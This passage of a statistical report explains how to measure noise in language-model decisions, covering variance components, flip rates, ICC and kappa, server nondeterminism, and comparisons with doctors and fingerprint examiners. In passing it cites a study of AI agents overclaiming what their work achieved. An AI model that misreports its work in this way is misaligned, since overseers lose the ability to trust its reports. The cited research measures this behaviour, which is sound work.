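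The auditor then analyzes both sets of judgments in the same way. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) divided up the variance in essay scores separately for human and AI raters. If each professional decides each case only once, the variation among their judgments combines level, pattern and occasion noise, so the fair comparison is with the model's total noise from prompts and runs, not with its run-to-run variation alone.

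### Dividing the variance into four parts

For a single model, each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the case, an effect of the prompt, an effect of that prompt on that case, and whatever changed on that run. If these effects are independent of each other, their variances add up:

variance = case + prompt + case-by-prompt + run

The case component reflects real differences between cases, such as a sprained ankle and a heart attack. The other three components are noise. If each prompt counts as a judge, the prompt component corresponds to level noise, the case-by-prompt component to pattern noise, and the run component to occasion noise. Unlike the human audits, this one can separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

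To estimate them, the auditor calculates four mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations that are free to vary. Suppose there are *n* cases, *k* prompts and *r* runs of each combination, with no scores missing. On average, the mean squares contain:

| Mean square | Deviations it summarises | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | Scores around the average for the same case and prompt | run |
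| Case-by-prompt | What remains of those averages after removing the effects of the case and the prompt | run + *r* × case-by-prompt |
| Prompts | Prompt averages around the overall average | run + *r* × case-by-prompt + *nr* × prompt |
| Cases | Case averages around the overall average | run + *r* × case-by-prompt + *kr* × case |

Each row includes noise from the rows above it, because an average of a few noisy scores is still somewhat noisy. Subtracting the right rows isolates each component.

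As an invented example, take a model that scores the urgency of 20 patients from 0 to 100, using five prompts and three runs of each, which makes 300 scores. Suppose the mean squares are 4 for runs, 52 for case-by-prompt, 592 for prompts and 1,552 for cases. Then:

- run variance = 4
- case-by-prompt variance = (52 − 4) / 3 = 16
- prompt variance = (592 − 52) / (20 × 3) = 9
- case variance = (1,552 − 52) / (5 × 3) = 100

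The square roots of the variances give noise standard deviations of 3 points for the prompt, 4 for case-by-prompt and 2 for the run. Real differences between patients have a standard deviation of 10 points.

Without the subtraction, an audit can find a prompt effect where none exists. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving a model identical inputs under several different prompt labels, so that the true effect of the prompt was zero. With two runs per combination, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. The correction also changed which of two models seemed more sensitive to wording. Qwen3.6's estimate fell from 0.025 to 0.005, while Gemma 3's only fell from 0.019 to 0.018. More of Qwen's variation was between runs, and the uncorrected estimates included part of that variation in the prompt effect.

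A variance can't be negative, but an estimate of one can be if the true value is close to zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, which is common practice. Feng and colleagues leave them negative, which is better when averaging over many cases, because removing only the negative errors would push the average up.

The method needs at least two runs of each combination because, as in human audits, the run and case-by-prompt components can't be separated with only one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used three runs for this reason. If some scores are missing, or the answers are yes or no, auditors often instead fit a mixed model, a type of regression that estimates the components together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards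 agency NIST, explains how to use these models for AI tests.

### Five runs or five prompts

In the triage example, a patient who gets one run of one randomly chosen prompt receives a score with this much noise:

√(3² + 4² + 2²) = √29 ≈ 5.4 points

Suppose the hospital can afford five runs per patient and averages the scores. If it repeats one prompt five times, only the run variance shrinks:

√(9 + 16 + 4/5) = √25.8 ≈ 5.1 points

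If it runs each of five prompts once instead, all three components shrink:

√((9 + 16 + 4) / 5) = √5.8 ≈ 2.4 points

Repeating the prompt removes about 6% of the noise, while varying it removes 55% at the same cost. The general rule, which Messing uses to plan evaluations, is to divide each variance by the number of independent draws in the average. Five runs of one prompt contain five draws of the run effect but only one of the prompt effect.

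The size of the advantage depends on how much of the noise comes from each source. If nearly all of it came from runs, the two plans would be about equally good. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the prompts share, and the arithmetic is somewhat different for a majority vote on yes-or-no decisions.

Averaging scores over many patients reduces some sources of noise but not others. Suppose the hospital scores 200 patients once each with the same prompt and reports the average. The case-by-prompt and run effects mostly cancel out, but the prompt effect doesn't, because it shifts every patient's score by the same amount. The noise in the average is √(9 + 16/200 + 4/200), or about 3.0 points, and adding more patients would barely reduce it.

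Overlooking this can make researchers too confident. In studies that Messing simulated with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, a single model and prompt served as the judge. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time, instead of 95%. Adding comparisons made the intervals narrower without bringing them any closer to the target.

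### Flip rates for yes-or-no decisions

Suppose a model grants an application with probability *p* each time. Two independent runs can disagree in two ways. The first run grants and the second denies, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the first denies and the second grants, with the same probability. So:

flip rate = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The flip rate is 2% when *p* is 0.99, 18% when it is 0.9, and peaks at 50% when it is 0.5. The variance of a decision coded as 1 or 0 is *p*(1 − *p*), so the flip rate is twice the run variance.

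Prompt wording can also add to the disagreement between runs. Suppose an application is granted 90% of the time with one wording and 50% of the time with another. Two runs disagree 18% of the time if both use the first wording and 50% of the time if both use the second, an average of 34%. If each submission instead gets one of the two wordings at random, the overall chance of a grant is 70%, and two independent submissions of the same application disagree 42% of the time. The difference in wording accounts for the extra 8 percentage points.

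Auditors have to estimate *p* from a limited number of runs, and putting the observed share into the formula gives a flip rate that is slightly too low. If nine runs out of ten grant an application, the formula gives 18%. Counting the pairs of runs that disagree is better. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the one denial disagrees with each of the nine grants, so the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. Averaging *p* across cases before applying the formula is also a mistake. If a model grants the same half of its applications on every run and denies the other half, its average *p* is 0.5 and the formula gives 50%, although its flip rate is zero.

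A low average flip rate can hide a group of very unstable cases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a model judge which of two answers was better, ten times per comparison, using a fixed version at temperature 0. On one benchmark, two runs of the same comparison disagreed 4.94% of the time. But the judgment never changed in 87.5% of the comparisons, and in the remaining 12.5% the flip rate was about 40%, which the formula gives for a probability of roughly 0.73.

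Some studies report how often a single run matches the majority verdict, which is always at least as high as how often two runs match each other. If the verdicts on a case split 90 to 10, a single run matches the majority 90% of the time, but two runs match each other only 82% of the time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 pieces of work by AI agents eight times each, with exactly the same input each time. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the pieces, and on average a single verdict matched the most common one 97.7% of the time.

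For an AI agent, the auditor should also decide in advance whether reaching the same decision through different steps counts as a change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures separately whether repeated attempts succeed equally often, take similar steps and use similar resources. A loan applicant mainly cares about the decision, while a compliance department may need the steps to be consistent too.

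### ICC, kappa and alpha

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. In the triage example it is 100 / (100 + 9 + 16 + 4), or 0.78.

Many decisions would still change, even though this sounds fairly reliable. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the hospital treats everyone above the average as urgent. Two scores for the same patient, each from one run of a randomly chosen prompt, would then fall on opposite sides of the cutoff about 22% of the time. With an ICC of 0.90, they would still do so about 14% of the time. A model can get a high ICC by telling a sprained ankle from a heart attack, but the decisions that change mostly involve patients near the cutoff.

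*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar contrast in real data. A version of Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, which also gives an ICC of 0.78. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them all five times. The ICC was still high because the model failed the other 63 tasks on every attempt.

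The ICC also depends on which cases the auditor chooses. If the 20 patients had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them instead of 10, the same noise would have given an ICC of 25/54, or 0.46. A system can therefore look more reliable just because its test included more extreme cases. When comparing a model with professionals, it is safer to compare the noise in points and to calculate ICCs only from files that both have judged.

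The ICC has several versions. The one above measures absolute agreement, so it counts a prompt that raises every score as error. A consistency ICC ignores that effect and would be 100/120, or 0.83. The consistency version is reasonable if the hospital only ranks patients and uses the same prompt for all of them. Some versions also treat the raters as a random sample from a larger population. Yang, Meng and Shen question whether this makes sense when one rater is a specific model and the others are selected groups of experts. They also want agreement with experts reported separately from agreement between runs, because a model can make the same mistake on every run.

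The same ratio can help decide how many runs an audit needs. Averaging more runs reduces the run variance, so the reliability of the average rises. In the *Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin aims for a reliability of 0.80, which requires four times the ratio of the variance between runs to the variance between the things being compared. For 250 different questions about brands, one or two runs were enough, and five gave 0.96. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs gave only 0.27, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.52. Even the top of that interval implies about 18 runs, and the bottom implies that no number would suffice. Żatuchin originally recommended fixed numbers of runs, then withdrew them because they rested on synthetic data, and now recommends a pilot. (Żatuchin's company sells a product that uses this protocol, and all five of the studies behind it came from the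 same research group.)

For categories such as grant and deny, auditors can correct for chance agreement with kappa, as for the NeurIPS committees. Krippendorff's alpha does much the same using disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Cohen's kappa, the usual version of kappa, compares two judges and calculates chance agreement from how often each judge uses each category. Krippendorff's alpha calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers, works with any number of judges and allows for missing answers. It can also count large differences more heavily than small ones, which is useful for grades or doses. Alpha suits repeated runs of one model better because the runs are interchangeable.

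Kappa and alpha can both be low when nearly all the decisions have the same outcome. Suppose two runs each deny 5 applications out of 100, and 3 of the denials coincide. The runs agree on 96 applications, but two runs that denied 5% at random would agree on about 90.5. Kappa is therefore (96 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or 0.58, and alpha is almost identical. If each run had denied half of the applications and they had still agreed on 96, kappa would have been 0.92. The flip rate is 4% in both cases, but the lower kappa in the first is useful because it reflects that 40% of the denials in one run were grants in the other.

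Shaik and colleagues used three models to grade each answer by majority vote. When they left out one grader at a time, the remaining two reached the same verdict as all three on 78% to 89% of claims, and kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. These figures are somewhat inflated because the two graders' votes also count toward the three-grader verdict.

### Three published decompositions

In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), Żatuchin divided up the variance in 12,933 AI answers about 20 brands. The study sent 15 prompts in eight languages to three providers. A separate sentiment classifier scored each answer as positive, negative or neutral.

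| Source | Share of variance, all languages | Share without English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brand | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Language | 26.5% | 5.1% |
| Provider | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Prompt | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Everything else | 69.3% | 91.3% |

It isn't safe to conclude that language matters far more than the brand, or that most of the remaining variation is random. English accounted for 591 of the 668 negative scores, although only about an eighth of the answers were in English. But the classifier's developers had tuned it on tweets, and English was the only one of the eight languages in their tuning data. Żatuchin's data can't distinguish between two explanations: the English answers may really have been more negative, or the classifier may have been better at detecting negativity in English.

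The 69.3% is not run-to-run variation either, because Żatuchin's model had no terms for interactions. A provider's unusual answers about one brand, for example, were counted under "everything else". Twelve of the 15 prompts also ran only once for each combination of brand, language and provider. An earlier version of the study used these data to advise on how to divide a budget between prompts and runs, and Żatuchin has withdrawn that advice.

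Shaik and colleagues' design is better at separating noise in the answers from noise in the grading, because they repeated both the answering and the grading. They ran each product three times on 120 questions about professional documents, and had the panel of models grade each set of answers three times. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points of accuracy.

| Product | Accuracy | Variation between sets of answers | Variation between gradings |
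| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The standard deviation of the answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times that of the grading. Shaik and colleagues label these figures as variances, but the ratio of the variances is roughly 2.6 to 9.6. They conclude that extra money is better spent on collecting new answers than on regrading old ones. Five prompts were better than five runs in the triage example for the same reason.

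These numbers are all small because each accuracy score averages verdicts on 5,414 claims. A product could get many different claims wrong on each attempt and still score about 59% every time, as happened on a smaller scale with the scenarios in *AgentLens*. The table is therefore weak evidence of how stable the answer to any one question was. The standard deviations are also rough estimates because there are only three sets of answers per product.

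The most extensive use of repetition comes from medicine. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) adopted two terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. They gave three models 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease. Each model answered every question and case 100 times with each of five prompts, giving 912,000 answers in total. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and the very small Llama 3.2-1B, so the scores are now out of date.

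Shyr and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, first between runs and then between the average answers to different prompts. These similarity scores have no common unit, so they can't be added up like the components of a variance decomposition or compared with the scatter among doctors. Two long answers can also be very similar overall and still end with different diagnoses.

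They also calculated how uncertain the model was about each next word. Their reproducibility score for this uncertainty compares its average under different prompts. If one prompt made a model confident of meningitis and another made it equally confident of migraine, the score would be perfect. The five prompts also asked for different styles of reasoning, such as intuitive or Bayesian, so differences between their results don't come only from rewording.

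Shyr and colleagues had physicians' ratings of whether GPT-4's answers to the exam questions were correct. For four of the five prompts, its correct diagnoses were no more repeatable than its wrong ones. With the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning, its word choices were more certain when the diagnosis was correct.

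## Variation when the same question is asked again

The same prompt can produce different decisions because the software draws each word at random, because the server's rounding errors vary with how busy it is, and because the provider may have changed the model since the last request. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the random draw.

### Random draws and fixed seeds

The random draw is often the biggest cause of this variation, which is why disagreement between runs almost vanished when Feng, Meng and colleagues set the temperature to 0. Some models don't allow that setting. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used a temperature of 0 for most of its language models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accepts only 1.0.

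An alternative is to fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its pseudorandom draws, so that the draws are the same every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this removes the variation caused by sampling, but not the variation caused by numerical differences that arise on the server.

Fixing the random seed makes a model's decision repeatable but no less arbitrary. If a model has a 30% chance of denying an application, about three in ten seeds will produce a denial, and rerunning the application with one of those seeds will produce the same denial. An auditor who used only that seed would measure a flip rate of zero and miss that most other seeds lead to a grant.

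### Rounding on a busy server

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so they have to round. Suppose a computer rounds every number to its first three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 three times still leaves 1,000. But if it first adds the three 4s to get 12 and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,012 and stores 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, so doing them in a different order can slightly change the probabilities.

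*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that a common explanation for why AI answers vary when the same question is asked again does not identify the main cause. The explanation is that graphics chips do many calculations in parallel, in an order that depends on which finishes first. But when the lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got exactly the same result every time.

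The lab instead traced the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up its long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which can change how the results are rounded. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, but the content of their requests doesn't affect the answer.

To see how much this matters, the lab sent a large open-weight Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The most common response appeared only 78 times, so two responses chosen at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

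If a model gives a person's birthplace as Queens in one run and New York City in another, both answers are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. An audit should therefore compare decisions rather than exact text, or it will count harmless differences as noise.

At temperature 0, rounding can change a token only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. A one-word verdict has one chance for this to happen, but there are many more if the model first writes a thousand tokens of reasoning. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model judged 400 code patches five times each, and its judgments varied less with reasoning turned off than at medium effort, which is consistent with this explanation. The comparison didn't include accuracy, so it is not a reason to turn reasoning off.

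Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the same approach.

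Even this fix guarantees identical answers only on the same hardware and software. For this reason, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared outputs across 12 hardware and software setups. It also points out that users often have no control over the hardware. A hospital that rents a model over the internet depends on its provider to apply the fix and to keep the hardware and software the same.

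Some researchers think identical answers are the wrong goal. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls variability "the heartbeat" of artificial cognition in its subtitle. The objection makes sense for testing, because a single fixed answer hides what else the model might have produced. It is much less convincing for a benefits office, where an applicant gains nothing from getting a different decision at a busier time.

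### Updates that nobody announces

An unannounced update to a model is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev changed none of its decisions over 96 repeated requests. But on another set of questions, seven of its 350 decisions (2%) changed between two rounds of data collection.

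The two results could have come from the same model with no update. If 2% of repeated decisions changed purely by chance, a set of 96 would contain no changes about 14% of the time. Jev's accuracy changed by only one question because most of the seven changes cancelled out, so anyone tracking accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of them.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions earlier work that used repeated outputs to detect whether a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Auditors who compare dates to check for drift, as Żatuchin does, should run the same cases several times on each date, because they can't distinguish drift from random variation with a single run per date. If two runs on the same day disagree on 2% of cases and two runs a month apart disagree on 6%, something other than random variation has probably changed the results.

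### Medical questions asked twice

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three models 150 patients' questions about breathing problems, using the models' public websites. About ten days later they asked the same questions again in new conversations. Physicians then compared each pair of answers and counted them as consistent if a patient would probably do the same thing after reading either one.

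| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent pairs | 141 (94.0%) | 134 (89.3%) | 127 (84.7%) |
| Pairs with a clinically meaningful difference | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Contradictory pairs | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pairs with a major change in urgency | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Acceptable answers, first round | 132 | 122 | 111 |
| Acceptable answers, second round | 130 | 120 | 108 |

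A major change in urgency could mean emergency care in one answer and staying at home in the other. Pairs with a major change also count towards the categories above them. A third of the questions described emergencies, a far higher share than patients would normally ask about, so the percentages don't apply directly to everyday use.

Many ratings changed between rounds, although the totals in the last two rows stayed similar. Grok's number of acceptable answers fell by only three, but its kappa between rounds was 0.59, which implies that about two dozen questions switched between acceptable and unacceptable. Some of those switches may have come from the graders. The physicians rated each answer separately, and their kappa with each other was 0.86 before they settled their disagreements.

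On these websites, Xiao and colleagues could see each model's name but not its exact version, hidden instructions or temperature, so they don't attribute all the differences to random variation. Their results still show what a patient might experience when asking the same question again ten days later.

Two consistent answers can also both be dangerous. In the first round, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in four of the 50 emergencies, and Grok did so in 11.

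Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, gave five models 100 prescriptions with 270 known problems, such as wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations, and repeated the test after only 24 hours. The ICC between the two rounds ranged from 0.818 for Doubao to 0.949 for Kimi. ChatGPT, tested in the old version GPT-4o mini, was more consistent than Qwen (ICC 0.936 against 0.839) but found fewer of the problems (45% against 57%).

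If the ICCs use the number of problems found in each prescription, as the main analysis did, they also don't reflect some changes. A model that found only a wrong dose in one round and only a drug interaction in the next would have a count of one both times. The models could also search the internet, so they may not have worked from the same information in both rounds. Doubao and Qwen were least consistent on drug interactions and on whether a drug suited the diagnosis, but very consistent on more mechanical questions, such as whether a drug came in the right form.

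How repeatable a model seems also depends on the statistic used to measure it. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models score six aspects of 122 patient summaries by medical students, on scales of two or three points. The models did this with four different prompts and repeated everything five times at temperature 0. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025. The ICC was never below 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. Both minimums came from the small Mistral 7B with the same prompt.

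Part of the explanation is that this ICC describes the average of five runs, whereas a student would normally receive the score from one. If *R* is the ICC of the five-run average, then:

single-run ICC = *R* / (5 − 4*R*)

An *R* of 0.88 therefore corresponds to only about 0.59 for a single run. The ICC also treats scores of 1 and 2 as closer than scores of 0 and 2, while kappa counts both pairs equally as disagreements. Stadler and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the models' scoring scale is offset from the experts'. But both statistics compare a model only with itself, and an offset shared by all five runs wouldn't make the runs disagree.

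The prompt made a large difference to repeatability. With instructions alone, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.59. It rose to 0.94 when the researchers added either three scored examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step".

### Which decisions flip

Verdicts flip most often on close calls, as the chemistry verdicts did in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. The verdict of Jev, the model in that test, depends only on which side of 0.5 its probability falls, so a change from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses it while a change from 0.90 to 0.88 has no effect. A chatbot that draws its verdict at random can flip even when the call isn't close. At a probability of 0.9, its flip rate is 18%.

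*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) shows that the rate of disagreement depends on the choice of cases. A model judged three times whether an answer met a given criterion. Two verdicts disagreed 5.4% of the time on medical criteria overall, and 9.5% of the time on criteria that between 10% and 90% of the answers met.

For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Opus 4.8 judged AI agents' reports of their own work eight times. Its verdicts on the same report differed mostly over whether the report was an explicit overclaim. Resampling the verdicts changed each of the study's main rates by less than one percentage point. One pass is therefore enough to estimate how often agents overclaim, but not always enough to conclude that a particular agent did.

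Sending a model's low-confidence decisions to a person works better for some models than for others, even though close calls flip most. In the stability tests of *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which included reworded as well as repeated requests, a reviewer who saw only decisions with a confidence below 0.9 would have seen all 23 of GPT-6's flips but missed 70% of Qwen3.5's and 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. High-confidence flips may occur because a model's confidence can reflect the reasoning it has just written, and another run might have produced firm reasoning for the opposite verdict.

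### Professionals who see the same case twice

Testing people this way takes months, because they first have to forget the case. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave each of 72 fingerprint examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had compared about seven months earlier. Nobody told the examiners that they had seen the prints before. For each usable pair, they could decide that the prints came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the evidence was inconclusive.

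The examiners repeated about nine in ten of their definite conclusions. Most of the others changed to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite conclusion. As with the models, the changes were concentrated in certain cases, with almost perfect agreement on some pairs and very little on others. Ulery and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult pairs, so changes might be less frequent in a more ordinary mix of cases.

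Breast specimens and scans show a similar pattern. The pathology figures in the table come from an earlier study that *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites, and the ultrasound figures come from *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*.

| Repeated judgment | Time between judgments | Agreement with own earlier judgment |
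| --- | --- | --- |
| Fingerprints: same finger | About 7 months | 89.1% |
| Fingerprints: different fingers | About 7 months | 90.1% |
| Biopsy: invasive breast cancer | 6 months | 92% |
| Biopsy: abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts (DCIS) | 6 months | 84% |
| Biopsy: benign, with some abnormal cells | 6 months | 53% |
| Ultrasound: features of breast masses | 1 month | kappa 0.77 |
| Ultrasound: features of breast masses | 2 months | kappa 0.66 |
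| Ultrasound: features of breast masses | 3 months | kappa 0.56 |

Pathologists were most consistent about clear cancer and least consistent about the ambiguous cells in the last biopsy row. The ultrasound results suggest that agreement falls as people forget their earlier answers. However, there were only three readings, and both of the lower figures include the third, so an unusual third reading could have produced much of the decline.

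Some professionals are more consistent than others. In *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon*, two observers each sorted ultrasound images of breast masses into categories of suspicion for cancer twice. Agreement between the first and second readings was a kappa of 0.64 for one observer and 0.83 for the other.

Clearer evidence can greatly reduce this noise. In *Inter-observer and intra-observer variability in immunohistochemical detection of endometrial stromal plasmacytes*, observers looked for a type of immune cell in tissue from the womb. Their agreement with their own earlier readings (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 with conventional slides, and from 0.93 to 0.97 with an antibody stain that marks the cells.

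A repeat test isolates occasion noise only if the evidence stays the same. In *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings*, two pathologists in Uganda examined 100 breast specimens twice, two weeks apart, first on glass slides and then on a screen. Their kappas for cancer grade were only 0.40 and 0.20. This low agreement could be due to the pathologists or to the change of format, much as a model's answer can change because of a new run or a new prompt.

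ChatGPT-5.5's 94% is higher than the fingerprint examiners' 89% and 90%, but this doesn't show that the model is more consistent, because the two studies used different cases and defined agreement differently. The examiners' training or standards might also have changed during the seven months between their judgments, which would be closer to a model update than to random variation in a model's answers. Stadler and colleagues used the same summaries for models and experts, but the two experts agreed on one set of scores and didn't score the summaries again. None of these medical and fingerprint studies had both people and models repeat their judgments on the same cases.

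Repetition also catches some errors better than others. The fingerprint examiners repeated none of the four false matches in the study and only 30% of their false exclusions, so a second look would have exposed most of these mistakes. In Stadler and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4, when given only the instructions, repeated its own scores almost perfectly but matched the experts' scores just 59% of the time, so running it again would have revealed almost none of its disagreements with them.

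### People and models in the same auction

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, compared people and models on the same tasks. In the main task, a seller set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, from 0 to 100 in each of 60 auctions. If the item sold, the winner paid the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever was higher. The researchers compared 40 participants from an earlier university experiment with 40 simulated sellers for each of three models. Each simulated seller had a real participant's background, such as age and field of study, and faced matching bidders.

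The people's reserve prices had a standard deviation of 23.25, compared with 7.60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.68 for GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models. The human figure combines differences between people with changes from one auction to the next, so it isn't a measure of occasion noise. Some of those changes had a reason, such as the number of bidders. The participants' average price rose to nearly 40 when there were ten bidders, while the models' averages levelled off between 20 and 26.

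The researchers ran each experiment on the models three times. The price sequences from different runs had correlations above 0.99, and changing the temperature made little difference. The correlations would be just as high, however, if one run had set every price five points higher than another. The researchers didn't retest the human participants, so the experiment can't show whether a particular participant would have set the same prices again.

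The auction also has a best reserve price, so we can look at bias as well. With a single bidder, a reserve price of *r* earns on average *r* multiplied by the chance that the bidder is willing to pay it. In one version of the task that chance was 1 − (*r*/100)^(1/3), and expected profit peaks at a price of about 42. In the other it was 1 − (*r*/100)³, and the peak is about 63. The best reserve price stays the same when there are more bidders.

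The people's average was 27.3 and the models' averages ranged from 16.1 to 23.4, so the models were more biased than the people. But the models earned slightly more, with average profits of 33.0 to 34.5 per auction compared with 32.8 for the people, probably because some people set extremely high prices and lost sales. The models' lower noise seems to have made up for their larger bias.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha found a similar difference in a second task, in which participants ordered newspapers before knowing how many they would sell. The models' orders stayed close to the best quantity, and the people's varied widely from round to round.

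The models could also pick up noise from human decisions. When the researchers showed the models the first 30 rounds of a real participant's auction and asked them to imitate it, the entropy of the models' prices, a measure of variation, about doubled but remained lower than that of people's prices. The models' prices also became more varied when the prompt told them to use the record only as a reference and to maximise profit. An organisation that includes its staff's past decisions as examples in a prompt may therefore add some of the staff's noise to the model's judgments.

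### Voting over several runs

One way to reduce run-to-run variation is to ask the same question several times and take the majority verdict. If each run grants an application with probability *p*, the chance that at least three of five runs grant it is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

When *p* is 0.9, this comes to 0.991. Two separate five-run votes then disagree about 1.7% of the time (2 × 0.991 × 0.009), compared with 18% for two single runs. The table gives the flip rate for other probabilities and numbers of runs.

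| Chance of a grant on each run | One run | Three runs | Five runs | 25 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 18% | 5.4% | 1.7% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 34% | 27% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 46% | 43% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting helps least when the answer changes often between runs. If each run has a 0.6 probability of giving one of the two answers, the result of a 25-run vote still flips 26% of the time, and at 0.5 no number of runs helps. If that probability were about 0.73 for all the unstable comparisons in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a five-run vote would still flip 22% of the time.

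These calculations assume that the runs are independent. At temperature 0, five runs usually produce the same output, so voting adds little. Voting is also unnecessary when the model answers with a single word, because temperature 0 already selects the most probable verdict.

When a model reasons before giving a verdict, running it once at temperature 0 can produce a different verdict from a vote over many runs at temperature 1. Suppose a model judging an application can begin its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first leads to a denial and the other two lead to a grant. At temperature 0 the software always takes the first path and denies the application. At temperature 1 each run has a 60% chance of granting it, so a vote over many runs would usually produce a grant.

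When a model gives numerical scores, researchers can take the median of repeated scores instead of the majority answer, so that one outlier has little effect on the result. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) had a model score each passage of generated text five times for qualities such as coherence and used the median score.

Taking a majority vote across repeated runs makes the more probable verdict win more often, even when it is wrong. If each run has a 90% chance of wrongly denying a valid claim, a five-run vote denies it 99.1% of the time.

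A narrow vote is a sign that the case is close. Five runs split three to two 62.5% of the time when *p* is 0.5, but only about 8% of the time when *p* is 0.9. An organisation that reports only the winning verdict omits this information.

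## Variation caused by wording, order and irrelevant facts

Suppose a council uses a language model to decide who gets emergency housing. An auditor could make changes that should not affect the decision, such as asking whether the applicant "qualifies" instead of "is eligible", putting the eviction notice after the medical report instead of before it, or adding a note about which football team the applicant supports.

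Wording, order and irrelevant facts are best tested separately because they have different remedies. A standard question stops staff from wording their requests differently, but it doesn't correct an applicant's spelling. Running each file in both orders exposes order effects, but it doesn't stop an irrelevant fact, such as a football team mentioned in the file, from affecting the judgment.

### Confirming that two versions are equivalent

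A changed decision is noise only if both versions call for the same decision, and it's easy to misjudge whether they do. For example, answering "no" to "Is John not covered by the insurance?" strictly means that John is covered, but many people would say "no" to mean that he isn't.

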